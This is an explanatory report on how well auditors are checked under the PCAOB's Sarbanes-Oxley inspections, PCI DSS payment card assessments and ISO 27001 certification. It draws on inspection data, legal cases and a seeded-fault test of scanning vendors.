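DeFond and Lennox (2017) avoided this problem by studying what auditors did after an inspection. Every US firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so they had no uninspected firms for comparison. They instead compared firms that had received more critical reports with firms that had received less critical ones.

They collected 13,933 opinions on controls that 102 audit firms gave for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They matched each opinion with the firm's most recent inspection report and calculated the share of inspected audits in that report that had deficiencies in the audit of controls. For example, they matched Deloitte's report of 7 December 2011 with every opinion the firm gave until its next report came out on 28 November 2012.

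Some audit firms have riskier clients than others, and inspectors became stricter with all firms over time, so comparing the raw numbers would be misleading. DeFond and Lennox therefore included fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each firm and each year. These remove lasting differences between firms and whatever affected all firms at once in a given year.

The model tests whether a firm that received an unusually critical report then gave more adverse opinions than expected for that firm in that year. For instance, Grant Thornton's deficiency rate rose from 3% in 2010 to 48% in 2013, while that of McGladrey, another large firm, rose only from 6% to 9%. If criticism changes what auditors do, adverse opinions should have risen more at Grant Thornton than at McGladrey. The model also allows for differences between clients, such as size, losses and previous opinion.

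Adverse opinions increased after critical reports. A client's predicted chance of receiving an adverse opinion was 2.0% if its audit firm was at the 10th percentile of deficiency rates (2.7%), and 5.2% if the firm was at the 90th percentile (38.5%). Deficiencies unrelated to controls made no clear difference, so auditors seem to have responded to the specific criticism they received.

Worried auditors might simply have given adverse opinions more freely, without getting any better at finding weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox offer several pieces of evidence against this:

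- Inspectors criticised how auditors tested controls and graded weaknesses. None of the inspection reports faulted a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion, so giving more of them would not have satisfied the inspectors.
- After critical reports, adverse opinions also became more likely for companies whose accounts later proved wrong, which probably deserved them. Indiscriminate adverse opinions would have weakened the link between wrong accounts and adverse opinions, and it did not weaken.
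- Firms that gave more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results in it.
- Audit fees rose after critical reports, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. The increase was statistically significant only at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

The result for companies whose accounts were wrong is the most persuasive, because it links the extra adverse opinions to companies that probably had weak controls. That result was not statistically significant for the smaller audit firms alone, though there were far fewer of their opinions to analyse. The fee result is weaker evidence, since auditors can also charge for useless work. DeFond and Lennox also say they can't tell whether the improvement was worth its cost.

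### What inspection left unsolved

The improvement was small compared with the size of the problem. DeFond and Lennox found that, among Big Four clients with materially wrong accounts, 19.9% received an adverse opinion on their controls in 2005, 3.8% in 2010 and 9.0% in 2013. Inspection may have helped to reverse the decline, but in 2013 more than nine in ten of these companies still received a clean opinion on their controls, and the share with an adverse opinion was less than half its 2005 level. These figures are lower than Rice and Weber's 32.4% partly because Rice and Weber counted only first restatements in which the company admitted a control weakness.

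Franzel reported a similar problem for 2014. Of the 3,874 companies with an auditor's opinion on their controls, about 438 restated earlier accounts that year. Over 76% of the companies that restated had a clean opinion on their controls for the same year, even though the error was by then public. Franzel acknowledged that some may have fixed the weakness before the year ended, which would make the clean opinion right, but took the figures as a sign that some weaknesses had gone undisclosed. Franzel had also heard that auditors struggle to convince a client that it has a material weakness when no misstatement has occurred.

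Franzel's figures are consistent with DeFond and Lennox's finding that criticism moved auditors in the right direction, and suggest that auditors had much to improve. Her speech also contains more direct evidence that inspection exposed wrong opinions. Auditors replaced 33 clean opinions on controls for 2013 with adverse ones, up from 22 for 2011, and some of these corrections came during or after a PCAOB inspection.

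Companies complained that auditors were adding work of little value to please the inspectors. Some audit teams told clients only that they had to do something "because of PCAOB inspections". Franzel believed that auditors probably did add such work in some cases, and that it could take time away from high-risk areas. This would be checklist drift, with auditors treating the inspector's expectations as the checklist. It is unclear how common this was. The median company with an opinion on its controls paid 4.08% more in audit fees for 2014 than for 2013, about the usual increase in those years, and Franzel saw no sign of a general effect on fees. But a median can hide large increases at the companies whose auditors had received the worst reports.

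### The disputed results of 2025

More recent figures are Part I.A rates, which cover opinions on the accounts as well as on controls, so they do not continue the control-audit series that ended at 36% in 2013.

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

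Most of the figures up to 2024 come from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025). The Big Four's rate for 2025 comes from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and the rates for all firms in 2024 and 2025 come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

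In 2025, inspectors reviewed 256 Big Four audits and found 20 deficient. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Smaller networks also improved, though from much higher rates. BDO's rate fell from 86% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

The PCAOB's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The PCAOB then cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and expected to employ fewer people (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). Its enforcement actions fell by 27% in 2025 to 37, the lowest number since 2021 (Cornerstone Research, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). Demetrios Logothetis,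 who had spent four decades at EY, became chairman in February 2026, after the 2025 inspection year had ended but before the board had issued its reports on the largest firms.

Some of the improvement was probably real. The Big Four's rate had already fallen in 2024, under the previous leadership. In September 2025, months before the new board members arrived, the acting chair said he was certain the large firms' rates would fall again. The inspectors were still largely the same people in mid-2026, according to King & Spalding. At Deloitte, at least, they had also chosen audits in almost the same way as the year before, picking 48 for risk and 12 at random in both years.

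The firms attribute their improvement to their own spending. EY called its result the direct outcome of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Accounting Today, 2026). EY has an obvious interest in this explanation and offered no evidence to separate the investment's effect from other causes. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, also sees real progress. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest networks' US firms in 2025 led to a restatement. But restatements after inspections were also in single digits in recent years, when deficiency rates were much higher, so the low number is weak evidence that audits improved.

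George Kramer, who worked for 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical of the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer puts the odds that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000. That rules out luck, but fits better auditing and softer inspection equally well. Kramer's argument from the trend is more useful. If the decline of the previous years had continued, the share of audits found deficient in 2025 would have been 14% to 17%, or about 36 to 44 audits instead of 20.

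Kramer suspects that the PCAOB removed findings after firms objected to their draft reports. All four reports on the 2024 inspections had the same date. The reports on the 2025 inspections are dated from 21 May (Deloitte and KPMG) to 22 July 2026 (EY), which might mean that some firms contested their findings for longer. The SEC could also have overturned findings, but the PCAOB would then normally have published redacted versions of the reports in the meantime, and Kramer found none. He admits that his explanation involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

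The regulators had given firms reason to object to findings. The SEC's chief accountant spoke in December 2025 of avoiding "unnecessary inspection findings", and the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. King & Spalding's memo describes a smaller auditor that appears to have had a finding removed through SEC review. None of this shows that any Big Four firm had a finding removed in this way.

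Results for other firms complicate both explanations. Among US firms that belong to no global network and audit more than 100 listed companies, the rate fell from 52% to 18%, which is hard to explain as a favour to the most powerful firms. Among the global networks' firms outside the US, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, although a general loosening of standards should have lowered it too.

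The firms may also have become better at passing inspections without improving their other audits to the same extent. Logothetis said in Ho (2026), *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, that firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to pick and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". The inspected audits would then look better than the rest. Audits picked at random should be more representative. Inspectors picked 24 this way at Deloitte in 2024 and 2025 and found none deficient, but with so few audits, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as about 12%.

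Some real improvement seems likely, because the fall began before the change of leadership and was visible by September 2025. The last and largest part of the fall is weaker evidence of improvement. In October 2026 Logothetis said that the PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes. Restatements might eventually help show how much of the fall reflects better auditing, because they do not depend on how strict inspectors are, and DeFond and Lennox found that half of them came within about 180 days of the misstatement.

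Deficiency rates may soon become less useful. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis fairly criticized the PCAOB for drawing conclusions about whole firms from a non-statistical sample of audits. He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control system and to use individual audits mainly to check how that system works in practice. He promised that inspectors would still review audit files, but said that the number of files and the way inspectors choose them would change. A rise or fall in the deficiency rate after that will be even harder to interpret than the one in 2025.

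## Payment card security assessments under PCI DSS

Inspectors of Sarbanes-Oxley audits judge auditors mainly by their audit files, which rarely show what the auditors missed. In the payment card industry, researchers have tested some auditors more directly by building an online shop with known security faults and having the auditors examine it. People who worked in the industry in its early years also described customers shopping around for lenient auditors.

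The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard, and US federal law does not require anyone to follow it. Before December 2004, each card company had its own security rules. In 2006, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council (the Council), which maintains the common standard and approves the auditors. The card companies still enforce the standard.

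### Three ways to show compliance

The standard applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. It has 12 broad requirements, on matters such as network security, access control and staff policies, and 79 more detailed ones, according to Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. A shop proves its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments, and the bank answers to the card companies. What the shop must do depends mostly on its number of card transactions, though the exact thresholds vary:

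| Method | What happens | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site assessment by a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) | The assessor checks system settings, reads documents, interviews staff and writes a Report on Compliance | Shops with over 6 million transactions a year, and some with 1 to 6 million |
| Remote scan by an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) | Software probes the shop's servers over the internet for known weaknesses | All shops, every quarter |
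| Self-assessment questionnaire | The shop answers multiple-choice questions about its own security | All shops |

Most online shops are small, so no independent assessor visits them. They assess themselves with a questionnaire, which is therefore not assurance, and a scan can confirm few of their answers. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could automatically check only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version for shops.

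### Shopping for a lenient auditor

By October 2007 the Council had approved 105 QSA firms and 135 scanning vendors, according to eWEEK's *Security Experts*. The shops being checked chose and paid them. Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was one of the vendors, said some customers disputed the severity of its findings because they needed to pass, and his company sent them to another vendor it thought would pass them more easily. Rich Mogull, an independent security consultant, said customers openly threatened to leave vendors that were too tough.

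Retailers could shop around for on-site assessors too. Network Computing's *PCI And The Circle Of Blame* quotes an unnamed expert who had read several reports on companies that passed and couldn't see how they had. A large clothing retailer told the magazine that its assessors had visited four of its 1,000 stores. The retailer said all the stores had the same configuration, which would make a small sample reasonable if true, but an assessor who visits four stores has little chance of finding any that differ.

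Some auditors also sold products to fix the faults they found. Mogull called this a huge conflict of interest and pointed out that a listed company's financial auditor may not also be its consultant. Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, replied that shops did not have to buy from the company that had scanned them. Vendors also had to suggest a class of products instead of recommending only their own.

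Even a careful assessor could struggle with the standard. Mogull complained that it did not distinguish between encrypting a whole database of card numbers, single fields within it or the files that held it, although some of these protect the numbers better than others. He said that Visa sometimes could not explain how it wanted assessors to enforce the rules, and he called compensating controls a "real gray area".

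This uncertainty leads to inconsistent assessments. The Gartner analyst Avivah Litan said in Digital Transactions' *The PCI Council Starts a Quality-Control Program for Assessors* that a retailer could get two different opinions from the same assessor within a few months, and that each change could cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. She blamed poor training and thought it was too easy to become a QSA.

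All this evidence is anecdotal, and some of it comes from interested parties. A vendor that considers itself strict has a reason to complain about lenient competitors. Russo answered that scanning vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools and that the Council checked each firm's experience, training and insurance every year. But he acknowledged that one assessor might quote $50,000 and another $10,000 for the same job, and the Council admitted that quality might be uneven. Despite his criticism, Mogull believed that the standard was improving security. Large retailers had begun to encrypt card data in their stores for the first time.

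### The audit of CardSystems

CardSystems Solutions processed card payments for other businesses. In 2005 it discovered that thieves had broken into its computers, exposing data on 40 million cardholders. It had passed an audit under Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program, a predecessor of PCI DSS.

In written testimony to Congress in July 2005, CardSystems' chief executive said that Cable & Wireless, an assessor approved by Visa, carried out the audit in late 2003 and found that compensating controls covered any deficiencies (Perry, 2005, *Written Testimony of John M. Perry*). Visa accepted CardSystems as compliant in June 2004. Merrick Bank told the House Financial Services Committee that it had insisted on this approval before it began working with CardSystems.

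After the breach, Merrick hired the security firm Ubizen to investigate. Ubizen found that CardSystems had been keeping transaction data against the rules, according to Merrick's testimony in CIO Insight's *Contradictory Charges Rattle Data-Loss Case*. It had done so since 1998, so the violation already existed when the auditors arrived. Merrick's witness said it was unclear why the auditors had not objected in their report. They might have overlooked the data, or known about it and accepted some other safeguard.

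Merrick sued Savvis, the firm it held responsible for the audit, over losses of about $16 million (Finextra, *Savvis faces bank lawsuit over CardSystems data breach*). Digital Transactions reported that Merrick's lawsuit described two engagements, one by Cable & Wireless in 2003 and one by Savvis in 2004, but Perry's written account mentions only the Cable & Wireless audit. The June 2004 report concluded that CardSystems had "implemented sufficient security solutions" (Hunton, *Liability for Data Security Auditors*), but the forensic investigators allegedly concluded that CardSystems was not compliant at that time.

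According to InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis Update* (2009), Savvis argued that Merrick had sued too late and had not properly alleged negligence. A lawyer interviewed by The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, also questioned whether an auditor owed any duty to a bank that was not its client. In January 2010 the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona rejected Savvis's request for judgment on the pleadings (*Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*, 2010). The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the audit had been negligent.

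Feedback on the assessment was therefore slow. The breach came to light about a year and a half after Cable & Wireless reported to Visa, and more than four years later the court was still dealing with preliminary questions.

### Whether a compliant company can suffer a breach

A Council spokesperson defended the standard to eWEEK, saying that the audits of CardSystems had taken place more than a year before the breach, and that CardSystems could not have been compliant because it had stored data that the standard prohibited it from keeping. The spokesperson added that no compliant organisation had ever suffered a breach.

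This depends on what "compliant" means. Banks and card companies usually know only that an organisation has passed an assessment, whereas the spokesperson meant an organisation that actually met every requirement. CardSystems was not compliant by that definition, but this makes the audit look worse, because the auditors had said it was compliant.

The claim that compliant companies never suffer breaches is weak evidence that the standard works. The standard has dozens of detailed requirements, so an investigator who arrives after a breach will probably find that the company broke at least one of them. The company then no longer counts as compliant, even if the violation had nothing to do with the breach.

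Such a rule, if applied strictly, also removes the feedback auditors need. If vaccines spoil at Harbour Cold Store and the agency simply declares that the warehouse can't have met the standard, the auditor never learns whether the refrigeration was already faulty during the audit, and so can't tell whether to test it differently next time.

The CardSystems case shows that investigators can sometimes answer this question, since Ubizen dated the forbidden storage to 1998. Rice and Weber did something similar for Sarbanes-Oxley audits. But in 2007 Russo said the Council did no forensic work and left breaches to the card companies. According to eWEEK, the Council had neither the means nor the intention to investigate assessors who had passed companies with poor security. A breach could therefore cause enormous losses without the Council's other assessors learning anything from it.

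### The Council's quality programme

The Council began checking auditors more closely in November 2008, when it had 164 QSA firms and 145 scanning vendors. Participation was mandatory, and auditors who fell short could face probation or lose their approval (PCI Security Standards Council, 2008). The Council mainly reviewed the auditors' own reports, with clients' confidential details removed. Russo later said that each QSA firm was reviewed every year or two, and that reviewers also looked at the evidence assessors had collected.

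The reviewers wanted thorough documentation. In January 2009 the Council put two firms, Payment Software Company and Fortrex, into "remediation", a period in which a firm must correct its failings. A Fortrex executive said in the comments on Critical Assets' *QSAs* (2009) that the firm's reports had lacked detail and the Council wanted every cell of the form to stand by itself. The assessment firm NetSPI welcomed the Council's new scoring system for reports. According to NetSPI's *PCI and Assessment Consistency*, some competitors had been cutting their fees and spending only two days on site, and customers could now compare firms more easily.

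Detailed reports make it harder to pass a company without examining it. But a reviewer who reads a full explanation of how an assessor tested a firewall still can't tell whether the firewall works, a limit the PCAOB's inspectors also face. Checklist drift is another risk if assessors concentrate on perfecting each cell of the report instead of looking for the most dangerous faults.

By October 2009 the number of QSA firms had roughly doubled in two years. American Express' *Qualified Security Assessors* (2009) lists 209 firms, six of which (about 3%) were in remediation. Payment Software Company and Fortrex were no longer in remediation, so at least eight firms had been put in remediation in the first year of the process. The six included IBM's Internet Security Systems and the accounting firms Crowe Horwath and RSM McGladrey, although Trustwave, one of the largest assessors, had said that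 concerns mostly involved smaller firms.

The 3% is not a deficiency rate, because a firm could enter remediation for lapsed insurance as well as for poor reports. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* weakened the warning further by declaring "full confidence" in every listed firm, including those in remediation.

Assessment firms rarely lost their approval altogether. In August 2011 the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) revoked the status of Chief Security Officers, an Arizona firm. According to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation*, the firm had failed to complete its remediation satisfactorily. The Council did not explain what the firm had done wrong, so other assessors could learn little from the case. An executive at another assessment firm told SC Magazine (*PCI Council revokes company's QSA status*) that he had not heard of any other revocation,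 though Russo said that some firms had left voluntarily. According to Anitian's *The Failure of the PCI-DSS?*, a blog post by another assessor, the Council had still removed only a tiny fraction of firms years after the programme began.

Revocation was also rare in the certification of payment equipment such as card terminals, where manufacturers choose and pay the testing laboratories. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) wrote in *How Certification Systems Fail* that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

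The Council also raised its entry requirements, though slowly. The change log in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) lists no revision between October 2008 and May 2015.

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Stricter rules on assessors' experience, independence, internal quality checks and record keeping, with a stronger process for audits, remediation and revocation |
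| December 2017 | Two professional certifications for each assessor, and a new associate grade for trainees |
| March 2021 | A yearly quality questionnaire, a conflict-of-interest policy, and training in the version of the standard that the assessor uses |

Under the 2021 rules, an assessor needs at least a year's experience in each of three areas of security, as well as in security auditing and in risk assessment. Assessors also need two certifications, one in security and one in auditing. The Council did not require both subject knowledge and assurance skills until 13 years after the standard appeared. Trainees must have a mentor who has been certified for at least three years and has recently led at least three assessments. Assessment firms may still assess customers that use the firms' own security products if they disclose this in the report. When they recommend one of their products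 as a remedy, they must also mention alternatives. The tighter rules are evidence of what the Council thought assessors lacked, but not of whether assessors became better at finding faults.

In March 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine assessment firms, including Mandiant, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Verizon, to hand over information for a study of PCI DSS assessments. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FTC asked how many clients had passed, how many had failed, and how many had suffered a breach within a year of the assessment. It also asked whether clients could influence the scope of an assessment or the drafting of the report. The breach figures could help identify lenient firms, after adjusting for some firms having riskier clients.

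The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reason to look into PCI DSS certification, because it had treated certificates in two different ways. Its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham accepted certification as a sign of reasonable security. But in 2015 it reached a $100 million settlement with LifeLock over allegations that included poor data security, even though LifeLock had kept its certification.

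### A test with planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues tested scanning services in 2019. They built BuggyCart, a working online shop based on software that real shops use, and planted 35 faults in it. Six concerned stored data, such as card security codes kept in a database, which a remote scanner can't see. CardSystems' storage of forbidden data was a fault of this kind. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

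The researchers tried six scanning services, four of them from approved vendors. Each service first scanned the shop with every fault present. The researchers then fixed only what that service told them to fix, and had it scan the shop again until it issued a certificate. The remaining faults were those a shop could have and still pass.

| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Faults found, out of 29 | Faults left when certified |
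|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The best service missed 28% of the faults, the other approved services missed 41% to 45%, and the worst missed 76%. Scanners 1 and 4 had identical results because they used the same scanning system, though one cost six times as much as the other.

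Several services also found faults and let them pass. Scanners 1 and 4 found 17 faults but required the researchers to fix only ten. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Better detection would not prevent this inconsistency, because the services had found the same fault and treated it differently. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient vendor may earn more because strict ones frustrate their customers, though the test can't show whether that was the reason here.

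Five of the six services broke the Council's scanning guidelines by not treating such faults as failures, and all six certified a shop that still had serious faults. For example, none objected that customers' login details could travel over an unencrypted connection.

Some of the misses reflect the limits of remote scanning. The researchers had planted eight faults in the shop's own web pages, including one that let an attacker enter database commands through the login form (SQL injection). Scanner 2 found two of the eight and the others found none, although their traffic showed that they had tested for them. Four general website scanners did little better on the faults that the payment card scanners had missed. Scanner 2 also reported a fault that did not exist, because it misinterpreted the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to change code that had nothing wrong with it to get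 their certificate.

The sample was small, with six services and one artificial shop, and the researchers say that it doesn't show whether approved vendors are better than unapproved ones. They did not test on-site assessors, whose work depends much more on human judgement. Version 4 of the standard has since replaced the version they used.

They also ran 17 non-disruptive tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 1,031 (86%) had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their scans, since banks require it, but could not confirm this. Much of the total comes from one fault, which only Scanner 2 had detected on BuggyCart: 760 sites loaded program code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with it. More blatant problems were rarer. For instance, 169 sites (14%) did not force visitors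 onto an encrypted connection, and 59 (5%) had left a database open to the internet.

Even so, the survey weakens the Council's old claim about breaches. If most shops break some rule at any given time, investigators will usually find a violation after a breach even when the violation didn't contribute to it, so the absence of breaches at "compliant" companies is very weak evidence that compliance prevents them.

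The Council passed the paper to the companies that run its tests, and told the researchers that it regularly warned or removed vendors after customer complaints. Vendors already had to pass an examination on a test system, supervised by the Council, to win approval, yet the approved services in the study still missed many faults. One possible reason is that vendors learn what a fixed test contains. The Council said it kept changing its test systems to prevent this. Anyone who used planted defects to train AI auditors would probably have to keep changing the defects too.

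## Information security certification under ISO 27001

Payment card assessors work from a list of requirements that the card industry wrote. ISO 27001 lets the organisation under audit decide which part of its business to certify and which security controls it needs. The standard developed from a British one, BS 7799, and was published in October 2005. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, a 2021 literature review by Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, ranks it as the third most widespread ISO certification, after ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Some companies need it to win customers. Netflix, for example, asks for it from the firms that do its post-production work.

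### What the certificate covers

An ISO 27001 certificate covers an organisation's information security management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines the organisation uses to identify risks to its information, decide what to do about them and check whether its measures work. The auditor concludes that this system meets the standard, not that the organisation is secure. Managers may knowingly accept a risk, and a company can suffer a breach without violating any requirement.

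The organisation first defines the scope, which is the set of activities, sites and computer systems that the management system covers. It then assesses the risks within that scope and chooses its controls. It must compare them with the standard's reference list (93 controls in the 2022 edition) and record the result in a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for every control it leaves out. For instance, a company that writes no software can omit the software development controls, and the auditor has to judge whether the reason is sound.

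Suppose Harbour Cold Store, the invented vaccine warehouse, chooses the scope "payroll and accounting systems at head office". The auditor finds strong passwords, tested backups and trained staff, and Harbour gets its certificate. The certificate is valid and accurate. But the hospital that buys the vaccines wants to know whether somebody could tamper with the temperature sensors or delete a bad night's readings from the log, and those systems are outside the scope. If Harbour's website says only "ISO 27001 certified", the hospital would have to ask for the certificate to learn the scope, and for the Statement of Applicability to learn which controls Harbour had left out.

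Large companies often certify only parts of their business. Culot and colleagues list well-known certificates, including those of several Microsoft business units and of Workplace, Facebook's communication tool for employers. The Workplace certificate was useful to employers that used the tool, but it gave users of Facebook's social network no assurance about their own data. More competent auditors would not solve this problem, because an auditor given a narrow scope may have done everything correctly.

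### From accreditor to auditor

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006, which adds requirements for information security. (Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar supplement, ISO/IEC 42006.) The certification body sends its own auditors or freelancers to the auditee, and someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a company without it can still sell certificates.

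Auditees can shop around for a lenient certification body, as some retailers did with payment card assessors, but certification bodies face stricter rules on selling advice than card assessors do. Under the third edition of ISO/IEC 27006 (ISO, 2015), a certification body may teach courses that contain only generic, publicly available information. It may also visit a client before the audit to check whether the client is ready, but it may not give company-specific advice during the visit.

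A certificate lasts three years. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and tests whether the system works in practice. Shorter surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and a fuller audit renews the certificate before it expires. The yearly visits give auditors some feedback, because they can read the auditee's records of security incidents since the last visit, but those records include only incidents that the auditee noticed and wrote down.

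Accreditation bodies also watch auditors at work. In a witnessed audit, their assessor accompanies the audit team to a real client, observes the interviews and tests without taking part, and reports on how the team performed. PCAOB inspectors and the PCI Council's reviewers work mainly from documents, but a witness can also notice when an auditor fails to ask an obvious question or accepts a weak answer.

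Auditors know when an assessor is witnessing their audit and probably prepare more carefully than usual, and an accreditation body can witness only a small share of audits. The assessor also doesn't know which defects the client has. If neither the auditor nor the assessor thinks to look for a serious defect, the audit will seem to have gone well, whereas a seeded-fault test would reveal the miss.

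### When the rules on competence arrived

Certification against BS 7799 began in Britain in 1998, so auditors had seven years of practice with a similar standard before ISO 27001 appeared.

| Date | Development | Since BS 7799 certification began | Since ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | European accreditation bodies publish guidelines for certifying information security (EA-7/03) | 2 years | – |
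| 2007 | First edition of ISO/IEC 27006 | 9 years | About 1½ years |
| 2011 | Second edition | 13 years | 6 years |
| 2015 | Third edition | 17 years | 10 years |
| 2024 | Revised edition, renamed ISO/IEC 27006-1 | 26 years | 18 years |

The first edition of ISO/IEC 27006 required auditors to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology, including two in information security. The third edition has separate clauses on how a certification body decides what competence it needs and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It also contains a binding annex on audit time, which limits how far certification bodies can compete by offering shorter audits.

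These rules came sooner than the equivalent rules for payment cards, which took 13 years. The years under BS 7799 probably helped, but they also make ISO 27001 a less clear example of a new regime than Sarbanes-Oxley. Even so, in 2015 ISO described the primary purpose of ISO/IEC 27006 as helping accreditation bodies apply their standards more uniformly, so the bodies that check the auditors can be inconsistent too.

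As with the PCI Council's entry requirements, the dates don't show whether audits improved after each edition.

### Differences between auditors

Direct research on the quality of ISO 27001 audits is scarce. Culot and colleagues searched for work published up to November 2020 and found 96 publications that discussed the standard in any depth. Only a third of the journal articles dealt with ISO 27001 alone. About half of the articles were conceptual and 7% were surveys. The reviewers sorted the research into five subjects: how the standard relates to others, why organisations adopt it, how they implement it, what results they get and how the context matters. None of the five is about the accuracy of auditors' judgements. Nobody appears to have published a duplicate-audit study or a seeded-fault test of ISO 27001 auditors.

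The best substitute for direct evidence on ISO 27001 is research on ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which use the same system of accreditation and certification but cover different subject matter. An information security auditor needs more technical knowledge than most quality auditors, so lack of expertise may be a bigger problem under ISO 27001.

*Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* (Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues, 2024) examines why ISO 9001 audits vary in South Africa. Certification bodies use ISO 19011, a set of international guidelines on auditing management systems, to write procedures for their auditors. The researchers approached the ten accredited certification bodies they identified and interviewed the people in charge of audits at the three that agreed to take part.

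The interviewees had attended the same training in ISO 19011 but interpreted some of the standard's clauses differently, and so gave their auditors different procedures. Many auditors are freelancers who work for several certification bodies, so one person may have to audit in different ways for different bodies. Sepeng and colleagues suspect that these freelancers contribute to the variation between audits, although sharing auditors might be expected to reduce it.

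The interviews also showed signs of checklist drift. Some audits relied on checklists that repeated the requirements of ISO 9001 and contained no technical questions. Auditors checked that staff followed a procedure, but not always that the procedure produced the right result. The interviewees said some auditors might use checklists to hide their incompetence. They also described auditees offering inducements for certificates, and certification bodies that saw no conflict of interest in helping a client build a system and then auditing it.

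Three interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the seven certification bodies that did not take part may work differently. But if certification bodies still disagree over basic audit procedures more than three decades after the ISO 9000 family was introduced in 1987, experience alone has not made their audits consistent.

Clients have a better opinion of their auditors. Castka (2013), in *Audit and Certification*, analysed 725 responses from organisations in Australia and New Zealand with ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 certificates. Between 17% and 22% of the organisations in each group had replied. Those with ISO 9001 certificates rated their auditors on a scale from 1 to 5, and the results for the seven certification bodies with the most respondents were:

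| Statement about the auditors | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| They are very knowledgeable about auditing | 4.24 | 4.60 |
| They have the necessary industry experience | 3.73 | 4.11 |
| They are consistent | 3.93 | 4.36 |

The scores fit the idea that auditors learn assurance skills more readily than they learn about each client's industry. But they are weak evidence of accuracy, because a client rarely knows what a second auditor would have concluded, and may describe an auditor as consistent for overlooking the same defect every year. Clients also scored compliance checks lowest among the things they expected from an auditor, and cared more about help with improvement. JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body for the two countries, conducted the survey jointly with Castka's university and had some interest in a favourable result.

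### Ceremonial adoption

An organisation can also adopt a standard ceremonially, producing the documents an auditor wants to see while the daily work hardly changes. The management researcher Olivier Boiral, who has studied this for years, conducted almost 50 interviews outside the workplace for *ISO 9000*. He sorted the respondents into enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators", who went along with the system superficially. Many respondents criticised the system.

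Boiral (2007) examined nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found gaps between what managers said about the system and what people did. However, organisations that followed the standard rigorously often made real improvements. In *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral drew on 65 interviews with managers and employees at eight Spanish firms. These firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically, more for internal reasons than because of outside pressure. Interview studies like these explain well how symbolic adoption works, but eight or nine organisations are too few to estimate how many certificates it affects.

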